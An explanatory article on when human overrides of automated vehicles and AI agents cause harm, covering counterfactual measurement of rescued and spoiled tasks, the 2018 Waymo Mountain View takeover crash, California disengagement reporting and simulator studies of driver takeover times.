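# Harm caused by human override of automated systems and AI agents

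## What a human override is and how it can do harm

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car ahead slows. Suppose the car ahead brakes gently and the cruise control has already begun to slow the car, but the driver has not felt it yet and brakes hard. The van behind runs into the car. If the driver had not braked, the system would have slowed the car in time. In another case, the radar misses a lorry stopped in the lane, and braking hard saves the driver's life.

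An override is any human act that stops, corrects or replaces what an automated system is doing. People override cruise controls, autopilots, computer-generated risk scores and, increasingly, AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or repairing software. Designers and lawmakers treat the power to override as a safeguard, and it often is one, but some overrides cause harm. Much of the vocabulary for describing overrides comes from research on automated cars.

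### Kinds of override

A takeover is an override after which the human performs the task directly. It may follow a takeover request, a signal from the system for the human to take control. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this signal a "transition demand". After giving it, the car must keep driving itself safely and legally while the person in charge gets ready, and it must also cope safely if that person never responds.

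The time budget is how long the system gives the human before it stops controlling the car or the car reaches the hazard. The takeover time runs from the system's request to the human's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers generally count an input as deliberate when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its range. In a handback, the human later returns control to the system.

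Many takeovers happen without a request from the system. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* adopts Lu's classification, which sorts changes of control by who starts them and whether they are compulsory. The human may choose to act, the human may have to act, or the system may have to give up control. A human has to act unprompted when the system fails without detecting the failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls this a "silent failure" and gives as an example the 2016 crash of a Tesla whose software failed to identify a truck.

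Who starts the override affects how it can go wrong. When the system requests it, the system has usually reached a limit it can detect, so somebody or something has to act. A person who steps in unprompted relies on their own judgement that the system is about to fail, which can be mistaken.

Overrides also differ in how much of the task the human takes on. In a correction, the human changes one output or gives advice, and the system carries on. Remote operators of driverless cars make corrections when they provide remote assistance, meaning information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself. When they steer, accelerate and brake from a distance, they are doing remote driving, which is a takeover. After a stop, nobody is doing the task. The EU's AI Act distinguishes some of these types of override for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, overseers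 must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system without further harm, and stopping does not guarantee one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) adopts an engineering definition, a state in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". It distinguishes this from what the car industry calls a minimal risk condition, the stable stop a vehicle makes when it cannot or should not continue its trip. That stop may be the best available and still be dangerous, for instance in a lane with fast traffic coming up behind. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that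 loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another car follows. They found this way of stopping unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

### Four ways to do harm by overriding, and one by holding back

A human override is a control action, so it can be unsafe in the four ways listed in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis. A controller may fail to take a needed action, may take an action where it creates a hazard, may take it too early, too late or out of order, or may continue it too long or stop it too soon. The handbook's running example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. An aircraft needs to brake after touchdown, but braking during takeoff can send it off the end of the runway, so the safety of a brake command depends on the context.

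The simplest harm comes from an unneeded override that disrupts something going well, as with the driver using cruise control. People are most tempted to do this when a system makes a visible mistake that it would have corrected by itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of AI agents working in web browsers and desktop programs and identified 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on the main set of computer tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Half of the timed recoveries took no more than two steps on the computer tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. If a supervisor had stepped in at every error, just over half of those interventions would have been for errors the agent was going to fix.

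Those hypothetical interventions would not necessarily all have been harmful. Duan and colleagues only observed the runs, so we cannot tell from their data how many a supervisor would have spoiled, and some interventions might have saved time. An agent can also recover from its errors and still fail the task. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none.

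A human can also be right to override but do it badly, by braking too weakly or steering the wrong way. This is more likely when they are rushed. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time to take over do so quickly but poorly, and tend to over-react. A badly executed override isn't necessarily harmful, though. If a car is heading straight for a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel and only scrapes along it, the driver has driven badly but still done better than the system would have.

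Other overrides leave the task half done. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server, copying each batch and then deleting the original. If an operator halts it midway, the records are split between two servers that are both in use, and the company might have been better off had the agent finished or never begun. A similar problem arises after an automated car has brought itself to a stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from flash ice to a violent intervention by a passenger. For each, a human operator must work out whether the cause has gone and then choose whether to leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic or let it limp somewhere else. European, German, Swiss and American rules do not specify this step in detail. A human who hands control back to a system before dealing with the cause of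 the takeover also leaves the task half done.

The last kind of harmful override would have helped a moment earlier but makes things worse because it comes too late. For example, a driver who dislikes a lane change that the car has begun can safely hold the car back at the start. But if the driver wrenches the wheel when the car is already most of the way across, it may swerve back into the path of a vehicle that has moved up to fill the gap.

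The harm of not overriding has to be weighed against all four. The handbook lists the missing control action first, and silent failures are the clearest case because nothing prompts the human to act. People who hold back for fear of interfering will sometimes let a system fail when they could have prevented it. Counting only the overrides that cause harm, or only those that prevent it, would distort the assessment of overriding.

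### What would have happened otherwise

An override does harm when the outcome is worse than the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the human had not overridden the system. If a car crashes after a human takes over, the takeover may not have caused the crash, since the car might have crashed anyway, perhaps at a higher speed. A takeover can also do harm even when the car arrives safely, because without it the car might have arrived just as safely and sooner.

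Nobody can observe the same event both with and without an override. Investigators can reconstruct the missing outcome from recordings or a simulation, and experimenters can compare many trials with overrides to many without them. With software, experimenters can make a closer comparison by starting the same task twice from the same point and letting someone intervene in only one run.

An estimate of both outcomes places every task in one cell of a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 tasks.

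| | Failed with overriding | Succeeded with overriding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed without it | A = 40 | C = 60 (rescued) | 100 |
| Would have succeeded without it | B = 90 (spoiled) | D = 810 | 900 |

The layout comes from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, who built it for an experiment in which a second model, not a person, interrupted AI agents in mid-task. Three rates describe the table, with N for the number of tasks:

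- The failure rate of the unaided system is p = (A + C)/N. Here it is 100/1,000, or 10%.
- The recovery rate is r = C/(A + C), the share of tasks that would have failed but succeed because of intervention. Here it is 60/100, or 60%.
- The disruption rate is d = B/(B + D), the share of tasks that would have succeeded but fail because of intervention. Here it is 90/900, or 10%.

Without overriding, B + D tasks succeed. With it, C + D succeed. The difference is C − B, the rescued minus the spoiled. Rescued tasks make up a share p·r of all tasks, because a fraction p would have failed and overriding saves a fraction r of those. Spoiled tasks make up (1 − p)·d by the same reasoning. So:

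change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

With the invented numbers, this is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.03, a net loss of 30 tasks in 1,000. The supervisors rescued 60% of the failing tasks and spoiled only 10% of the healthy ones, but they did more harm than good because there were nine times as many healthy tasks.

Overriding helps on balance when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, and so the break-even failure rate is:

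p* = d/(r + d)

Here p* is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If the unaided system failed on 20% of tasks, the same overriding would rescue 120 and spoil 80, a net gain of 40. The formula treats all failures as equally serious, which they often are not. As a system improves, p falls, and overriding that once did more good than harm can start to do net harm, even if the people doing it are no worse at it than before. They can avoid this by overriding more selectively or more gently, since either change lowers d.

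Estimating r and d is harder than the table suggests. Suppose an experimenter assigns tasks at random to two large groups, allows overrides in only one, and finds that 90% of tasks succeed without overrides and 87% with them. Overrides caused a net loss of 30 tasks per 1,000, but these percentages don't show how many tasks they spoiled. They may have rescued none and spoiled 30, or rescued all 100 failing tasks and spoiled 130. Any combination in between with the same net loss is also possible. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a statistical paper on interventions in general, shows that even experimental data cannot pin down the share of cases that an intervention harmed, though they can set bounds on it. An intervention with an average effect of zero can therefore have harmed a large share of cases.

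Running each task twice fills in the table, but chance affects the count in each cell. An agent that fails at random on one attempt in ten will succeed on some tasks in only one of the two runs, even if nobody intervenes. These chance rescues and losses cancel out on average in the net change, but they raise both r and d.

### Harm per task and harm per override

The disruption rate is the share of otherwise successful tasks that people spoil under a policy of letting them supervise the system and step in when they see fit. Somebody who asks how often overriding causes harm usually wants a different figure, the share of overrides that turned out badly, and the two can differ widely.

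Suppose the supervisors overrode 250 of the same 1,000 tasks, once each. They spoiled 90, rescued 60 and did not change the result of the other 100. The harm per override is 90/250, or 36%, while d is still 10%. If they had overridden all 1,000 tasks and still spoiled 90 and rescued 60, the harm per override would be 9%. If they had overridden only the 150 tasks whose results changed, it would be 60%. The rates p, r and d are the same in all three cases, so no one can calculate the harm per override from them without also knowing the number of overrides.

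Rates per task are easy to confuse with rates per intervention. Vasudev and colleagues define the recovery rate r per task, with the number of tasks that would have failed as the denominator, and report values of 25%, 17% and 12% for three models. In an appendix they present the same percentages as rates per intervention, so that 25% becomes "1 in 4 interventions leads to recovery". But the two rates are not interchangeable, because their agents received on average between 0.73 and 2.78 interventions per task, depending on the model and the settings. When a task contains several overrides, it may also be unclear which one made it fail.

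Most studies of overriding report neither rate. The literature that Liang and colleagues reviewed covers how long drivers take to respond, how long the system gives them, and how well they then cope. None of these measures compares the drive with the same drive without a takeover. Researchers cannot measure d in experiments where the car meets a hazard it cannot handle, because hardly any of the trials would have ended well without the driver. Disruption can appear only where the system would often have managed alone, which is more likely when drivers take over on their own initiative. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) identifies those takeovers as a gap in the research, most of which concerns takeovers that the system requests.

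## The Waymo test driver who took control and hit a motorcyclist

On 19 October 2018 a test driver for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, took control of a minivan that was driving itself and hit a motorcyclist. He took over on his own judgement because a car to his left was moving towards his lane. Waymo later concluded that its software would have avoided a collision if he had left it in control. How far to believe that conclusion depends on how the company simulates what would have happened.

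### The crash

Waymo described the crash in a *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* that it filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. At 7:16 on a clear, dry morning, the minivan was heading west along El Camino Real in Mountain View at about 21 mph, in the middle of three lanes. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in the left lane began to move into the middle lane to avoid the truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the right lane. A motorcyclist who had been behind the minivan, travelling at about 28 mph, had just entered the right lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided. The rider reported injuries and went to hospital.

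The motorcycle was going 7 mph faster than the minivan, so it gained about three metres every second. If the driver had checked his mirror two seconds earlier, he would have seen it about six metres further back, perhaps still directly behind him.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* that the test driver took the wheel while concentrating on the merging car and did not see the motorcyclist change lanes. The software was tracking the position, direction and speed of everything around the minivan, and according to Krafcik it correctly predicted what both the merging driver and the motorcyclist would do.

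Krafcik wrote that in Waymo's simulation the software slowed the minivan and moved it slightly within its own lane, and there was no collision. If that is right, the override was unnecessary. If the merging car would have hit the minivan, the driver was right to act but chose the wrong manoeuvre, because he could have braked instead. From 21 mph, firm braking at 5 metres per second squared stops a car in about nine metres and two seconds.

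### Simulating a drive without the takeover

Waymo ran a simulation after every takeover, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article carried by Government Technology. The company explained its method two years after the crash, when Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to takeovers in Arizona. It works like this:

1. Engineers take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
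2. They run the version of the driving software that the car was using at the time and simulate where it would have driven.
3. They check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user, who at this stage follows their recorded path.
4. If it does, they replace the recorded path with one from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
5. If the two still touch, they count a contact and estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

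The fourth step is there because other people react to what a car does. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the car behind drives through it because it is still following its recorded path, whereas a real driver would probably have slowed down.

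The model of human reactions gives a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary between people and from moment to moment. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some drives that ended safely in simulation might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted.

The method can also make the software look safer than it is. It uses the reaction model only when the paths overlap, but the recorded paths may already reflect the takeover. Suppose a test driver swerves, and a merging driver is startled and backs off. In the simulation, the merging driver still backs off, although the car has done nothing startling. The paths never overlap, so the method credits the software with a safe outcome.

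In the Mountain View case, Waymo could not use the motorcycle's recorded path after the takeover, because by then the minivan was moving into its way. Waymo had to assume that the rider would have continued along the right lane, which seems reasonable. The merging driver is harder to predict, because whatever that driver did next happened while the minivan was getting out of the way. If the minivan had stayed in the middle lane, the driver might have pulled in ahead of it, turned back or hit it.

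Nobody outside Waymo could check how the company had dealt with this. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* pointed out that Waymo had released no empirical data about the incident. Neither the form nor Krafcik's post gives the distance to the merging car or the direction of the slight move within the lane. A move away from the merging car would have been towards the motorcycle. Waymo was also judging its own product, and the crash came days before it became the first company allowed to test cars in California without a driver. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) answered "Maybe" to whether the minivan would have missed the motorcycle, and argued that technology firms are reluctant to admit gaps in their hardware.

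Waymo claimed that, without the takeover, the minivan would not have hit the motorcycle and the merging car would not have hit the minivan. The first part needs little support from the simulation, because the rider was in the right lane and the minivan would have stayed in the middle one. The second part rests entirely on the simulation, but even if Waymo was wrong about it, the result would probably have been minor. Schwall and colleagues list eight contacts, one real and seven simulated, in which another vehicle changed lanes into a Waymo car, and they expected no injury in any of them. So the takeover probably did harm, even though Waymo never published enough to establish that the software would have avoided every collision.

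### Collisions that takeovers prevented

One crash cannot show how often takeovers cause or prevent harm. Schwall and colleagues provide much of the evidence on prevention. Their paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove themselves around Phoenix in 2019 with a test driver at the wheel, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or people, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases, a test driver took over and avoided a contact that occurred when the event was simulated without the takeover. Takeovers also made two of the 20 real contacts less severe, according to the simulations. The paper reports 18 real and 29 simulated contacts because it counts those two by their simulated outcomes.

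Some of the collisions that test drivers avoided would have been serious. Late one night, a car driving on the wrong side of the road came towards a Waymo car. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. In the most severe case, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car braked and slowed by 12 mph but still hit the other car.

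These 27 cases are the rescued drives in the previous section's two-by-two table. Schwall and colleagues give no figure for the spoiled drives, in which a takeover led to a contact that would not otherwise have happened, but a rough upper limit is 17. There were 20 real contacts, of which one happened with nobody at the wheel and two would have been worse without the takeover.

The true number is probably much lower. In 13 of the 17, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. The paper describes these Waymo cars as stopped or nearly stopped, slowing gradually or holding a steady speed, which suggests that the test drivers did not cause the collisions by braking sharply. In the other four, another vehicle reversed into the car, changed lanes into it or ran a red light, or a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into it. None of the 17 resembles the Mountain View crash, in which the test driver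 moved into somebody else's path. Even if takeovers had caused all 17, they would still have prevented more contacts than they caused.

This limit holds only if the paper includes every contact that followed a takeover. A takeover ends automated driving before the impact, so a company can record the resulting crash as a human driver's. Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" on the form for the Mountain View crash, and Krafcik called the crash a "manual collision". The Phoenix data include at least two contacts after takeovers, but Schwall and colleagues don't say how soon after a takeover a contact had to happen to be counted.

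The paper reports that more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The 29 simulated contacts were therefore less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Fewer than one in 1,000 prevented or softened a contact, and fewer than one in 1,700 caused one, even if takeovers caused all 17. Both rates are low partly because the paper counts every time automated driving ended, and only a tiny fraction of those had anything to do with safety. Both rates would be higher among takeovers made for safety reasons, but the paper does not give how many there were.

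Waymo's test drivers are also unusually good at this job. The company picks people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and monitors them for drowsiness. They can focus fully on the road and the software. Ordinary drivers would probably prevent fewer collisions and might cause more. The net benefit of takeovers also falls as the software improves, and the software here was the 2019 version.

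### Why California's disengagement reports cannot supply the rate

California long required companies to report "disengagements" during testing, occasions when automated driving ended because of a technical failure or a safety concern. These reports might show how often takeovers cause harm. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* found that nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016 and that none resulted in an accident. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which here is roughly one accident per 860 disengagements.

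But in disengagement reports, companies gave the circumstances, the location and a brief reason, not what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. A takeover that prevented a crash could therefore look the same as one that interrupted a safe drive or one that narrowly missed a motorcyclist.

It was also unclear what companies had to count as a disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered detected failures and cases where safety required the test driver to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the same rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The definition makes a large difference to the count. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles for 2016, or one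 every 5,100 miles. Its Phoenix figures, which use a broader definition, imply at least one every 210 miles, even though the software was three years newer.

The counts also depend on the drivers and the routes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car more, even if the car has not changed. Companies also test different vehicles on different routes (Lin, Guo and colleagues, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026), so a low rate may reflect easy roads. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

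The DMV abolished the reports in new regulations on 28 April 2026, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report hard braking, cars stuck in traffic lanes, miles driven and takeovers that follow a system failure. This may better show how reliable the cars are, but it makes harmful takeovers harder to study. The Mountain View driver took over out of caution while the software was working. A crash like his would still produce a collision report, but the many precautionary takeovers that end safely would not appear in the new figures. Without them, nobody can use the state's data to calculate what share of takeovers end in a collision.

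### Replaying takeovers in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have started to rebuild real takeovers in simulation, mainly to train better driving software. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used recordings from production cars in three Chinese cities to reconstruct difficult scenes in which a human had taken over, then let the software drive through them alone. It passed 416 of 587 valid scenes (71%), meaning that it produced a usable path and hit no vehicle, obstacle or kerb. It passed 87% of the scenes in which another vehicle cut in, the closest match to the Mountain View crash, but only 41% of those in which it had to get round an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

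If the simulation is accurate, the software could have avoided a collision without help in about seven of every ten scenes. The takeovers in those scenes may still have been harmless, since the human may have driven just as safely. Some may even have been necessary, because the software could have avoided a collision but missed a turn or frightened its passengers. Over a third of the takeovers in the original recordings concerned navigation. In terms of the two-by-two table, Ren and colleagues estimate how many drives would have failed or succeeded without the human, but not how many failures the human prevented or how many successes the human turned into failures.

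Drivers may also have good reasons to act early. *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of encounters between automated cars and other road users, includes a takeover by a safety driver who still had plenty of room but acted on how he expected the situation to develop. Most takeovers in the dataset happened in tighter situations. At the closest point, the median takeover was 0.97 seconds from a collision, compared with 2.99 seconds for ordinary encounters.

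The software that Ren and colleagues tested failed in 29% of scenes, while Waymo's simulations produced a contact after fewer than 0.1% of takeovers. These rates can't be compared directly, because Ren and colleagues chose difficult scenes and Waymo counted every takeover, including routine ones. Other cars in Waymo's simulations can also brake to avoid a collision, whereas those in Ren and colleagues' simulations only follow their recorded paths.

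Letting simulated road users choose their own paths creates a different problem, because they may never do whatever made the driver take over. A cyclist who shot across the junction in reality may wait at the kerb in the simulation. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2,843 disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou, addresses this by alternating between two kinds of training run. In one, the cyclist repeats the recorded dash before a behaviour model takes control, and in the other, the model takes control as the dash begins.

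*RECAST* (2026) ran the same driving software through the same manoeuvres in simulation and got different outcomes when it changed how the other vehicles were drawn. A crash in a replay may therefore come from a badly drawn car, in which case it is not evidence that the human needed to take over.

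## Simulator studies of drivers taking over from automation

The test driver in Mountain View was watching the road when he took control, but drivers of some automated cars may not be. With conditional automation (Level 3 on the industry's scale), the car does all the driving in certain conditions and the driver can look away, but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Researchers study takeovers mainly in driving simulators, because surprising distracted people with hazards on a real road would be dangerous.

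Simulator studies measure how fast drivers respond to a takeover request and, less often, how well they then drive. The results explain much about how a necessary takeover can go wrong.

### A typical experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment, reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back*, that many later researchers have borrowed from. They put 32 BMW employees individually into a full-size car on a moving platform with a wide view of a simulated motorway. The car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while the participants did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console, with a graph of their score to keep them motivated. The researchers told them the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over.

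After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing crashed cars. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to look to know that. For comparison, another 17 people drove the same road manually and met the same wreck without an alert. The researchers excluded some participants for reasons such as motion sickness or noticing the accident early, which left 28 who took over from automation and 13 who drove manually.

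The simulator recorded steering, pedal use, acceleration and the car's path across the lanes, while cameras and an eye tracker recorded what the driver did. Other experimenters also record how close the car came to a collision, how much it wandered in its lane and whether it crashed. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of takeover outcomes in the literature and no agreed standard. Some of these measures conflict. For example, a driver who brakes very hard stays far from the obstacle ahead, which counts as a good result on one common measure, but the braking frightens the passengers and may cause a crash behind.

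The distracting tasks vary too. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, in which the most common task was playing a game. Most experimenters made the task compulsory, and some gave points for doing it well. Only five studies let at least some participants decide when to do it. Real drivers might put the game down when they see heavy traffic ahead, so compulsory tasks probably make people more distracted than they would choose to be.

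### Why the hands are ready before the driver is

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the alert, look up, get their hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. These stages overlap, and the hands often reach the wheel before the driver understands the scene. Grabbing the wheel is a practised movement that requires no knowledge of the traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed across takeover situations, as one would expect if drivers got ready before working out what was happening.

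Drivers take longer to understand the situation because much of the information is out of view. Someone who looks up from a tablet sees the wreck ahead almost at once, but may start to act before finding out how fast the next car is approaching from behind or whether there is a motorcycle in the blind spot. In the BMW experiment, many of the drivers who changed lanes glanced at the side mirror and used the indicator, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues concluded that there could have been collisions in both groups if another vehicle had been in the blind spot. The Waymo test driver made the same kind of mistake when he moved away from one vehicle and hit another.

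Carmakers often check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that both are only weakly related to whether a takeover is safe. The first deliberate turn of the wheel, which marks the end of the takeover time, is a better sign that the driver has chosen what to do, though they may have chosen without looking behind.

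### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Most experiments tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

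Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. A driver with half a minute to spare may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and a very short one may mean that the driver was in trouble.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average difference in takeover time for some of these comparisons.

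| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
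| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

Some of these averages, including the ones for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert, come from five or fewer studies. The large effect of holding something is better supported. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, which covered only Level 3, Shi and Bengler (2022) found that having to put something away slowed drivers by 0.625 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a visual task (0.326). If takeover times followed a bell curve, the average driver who had to put something away would be slower than about 73% of those who did not. Mounting a phone on the dashboard would avoid some of that delay, though the driver would still be looking at it.

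Drivers take over more slowly in dense traffic because they have more to check. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic. Alerts that drivers can hear or feel probably work better than purely visual ones because a driver absorbed in a tablet can miss a dashboard icon.

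Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. Older drivers react more slowly in general, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in the non-driving task.

Takeovers on real roads have been faster. Liang and colleagues cite Favarò and colleagues (2019), who examined 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests in California. Drivers averaged between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the average in the mostly simulated experiments, but the simulators may not be the cause, because the people in the California tests were supervising experimental cars and had a reason to watch the road. A car owner watching a film will probably respond more like the participants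 in the simulators.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer. An average of 2.72 seconds therefore does not show that a 3-second warning would be enough for most people. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015), also in Liang and colleagues' review, the median was 3.5 seconds. The slowest takeover, at 6.7 seconds, was 3.2 seconds above the median, and the fastest, at 1.4 seconds, was 2.1 seconds below it.

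Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that designing for the average driver leaves out much of the driving population. The drivers left out are the ones most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that experiments with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers are. However, they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that they cannot establish a safe time budget from their data.

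The published average takeover times also leave out the worst responses, because a participant who never takes over has no takeover time to record. If 19 participants take over in 3 seconds and one never does, the average is still 3 seconds, even though one car in twenty hits the obstacle.

### Fast responses and poor ones

The BMW experiment shows how drivers use extra time. The peak acceleration in the table includes both braking and swerving.

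| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over began to brake about one second later than those given 5, so they used roughly half the extra time to decide and the rest for the manoeuvre. Those who steered used about 1.4 of the 2 extra seconds before they turned the wheel. Drivers with 7 seconds also braked less and relied more on steering around the wreck. In the 5-second group, three people were so overwhelmed that they made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

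Gold and colleagues concluded that a shorter time budget makes drivers respond faster but generally worse. However, the difference in peak acceleration between the two budgets was not statistically significant. With groups of 15 and 13 people, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 42% of the time if the budget had no effect. The difference between automated and manual driving was much clearer, with people taking over from automation braking or swerving two to three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. Even drivers who took over with 7 seconds had about twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers with 5, although they had more time left when they began to act. The two extra seconds did not fully make up for the manual drivers' existing awareness of what was around them.

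Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments from 48 articles. They found that drivers took over less well when they had been doing something other than driving, particularly if it used the same abilities as driving, such as vision. They found only "weak evidence" that having less time to take over made performance worse. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect.

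It is well established that drivers act faster when given short time budgets, but less certain how much worse they drive. This is partly because researchers have measured how quickly drivers respond far more often than how well they drive. Shi and Bengler complain that numerous studies report only reaction times. Experimenters also use different hazards and different measures of driving quality, which makes a modest effect hard to detect when their results are pooled.

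*PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standardised way to assess takeovers, reports two studies with similar set-ups. When the researchers cut the time budget from 8 seconds to 5.5, drivers reacted faster and more strongly, and were even more inclined to brake first. Braking is often reasonable for a driver who doesn't yet understand the scene, because it gives them more time, but it is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

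Time pressure may also stop drivers from using the car's suggestions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, ran simulator studies in which an automated car made suggestions, such as whether to avoid a possible collision, that were sometimes wrong. They first asked 315 people how good or bad various outcomes would be, then used the answers and the car's accuracy to calculate which decision had the highest expected value. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their decisions came close to this optimum. With less time, they tended to make simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding the other car whatever the system suggested.

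That result implies that a late alert can cause an unneeded override. Suppose an automated car has correctly judged that a merging van will stay in its lane, and it advises the driver to carry on. A driver who has five seconds to respond may look, agree and do nothing, but the same driver might swerve if given only two seconds, because swerving feels safer than waiting.

### Collisions and the first seconds of control

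Collisions are the most important outcome, but only eight of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported crash rates, while all 36 reported takeover times. Both measures were lower in simple experiments that had no distracting task and used basic simulators. The crash rates therefore depend heavily on how difficult the researchers made the scenario, and it would be a mistake to apply them to real traffic.

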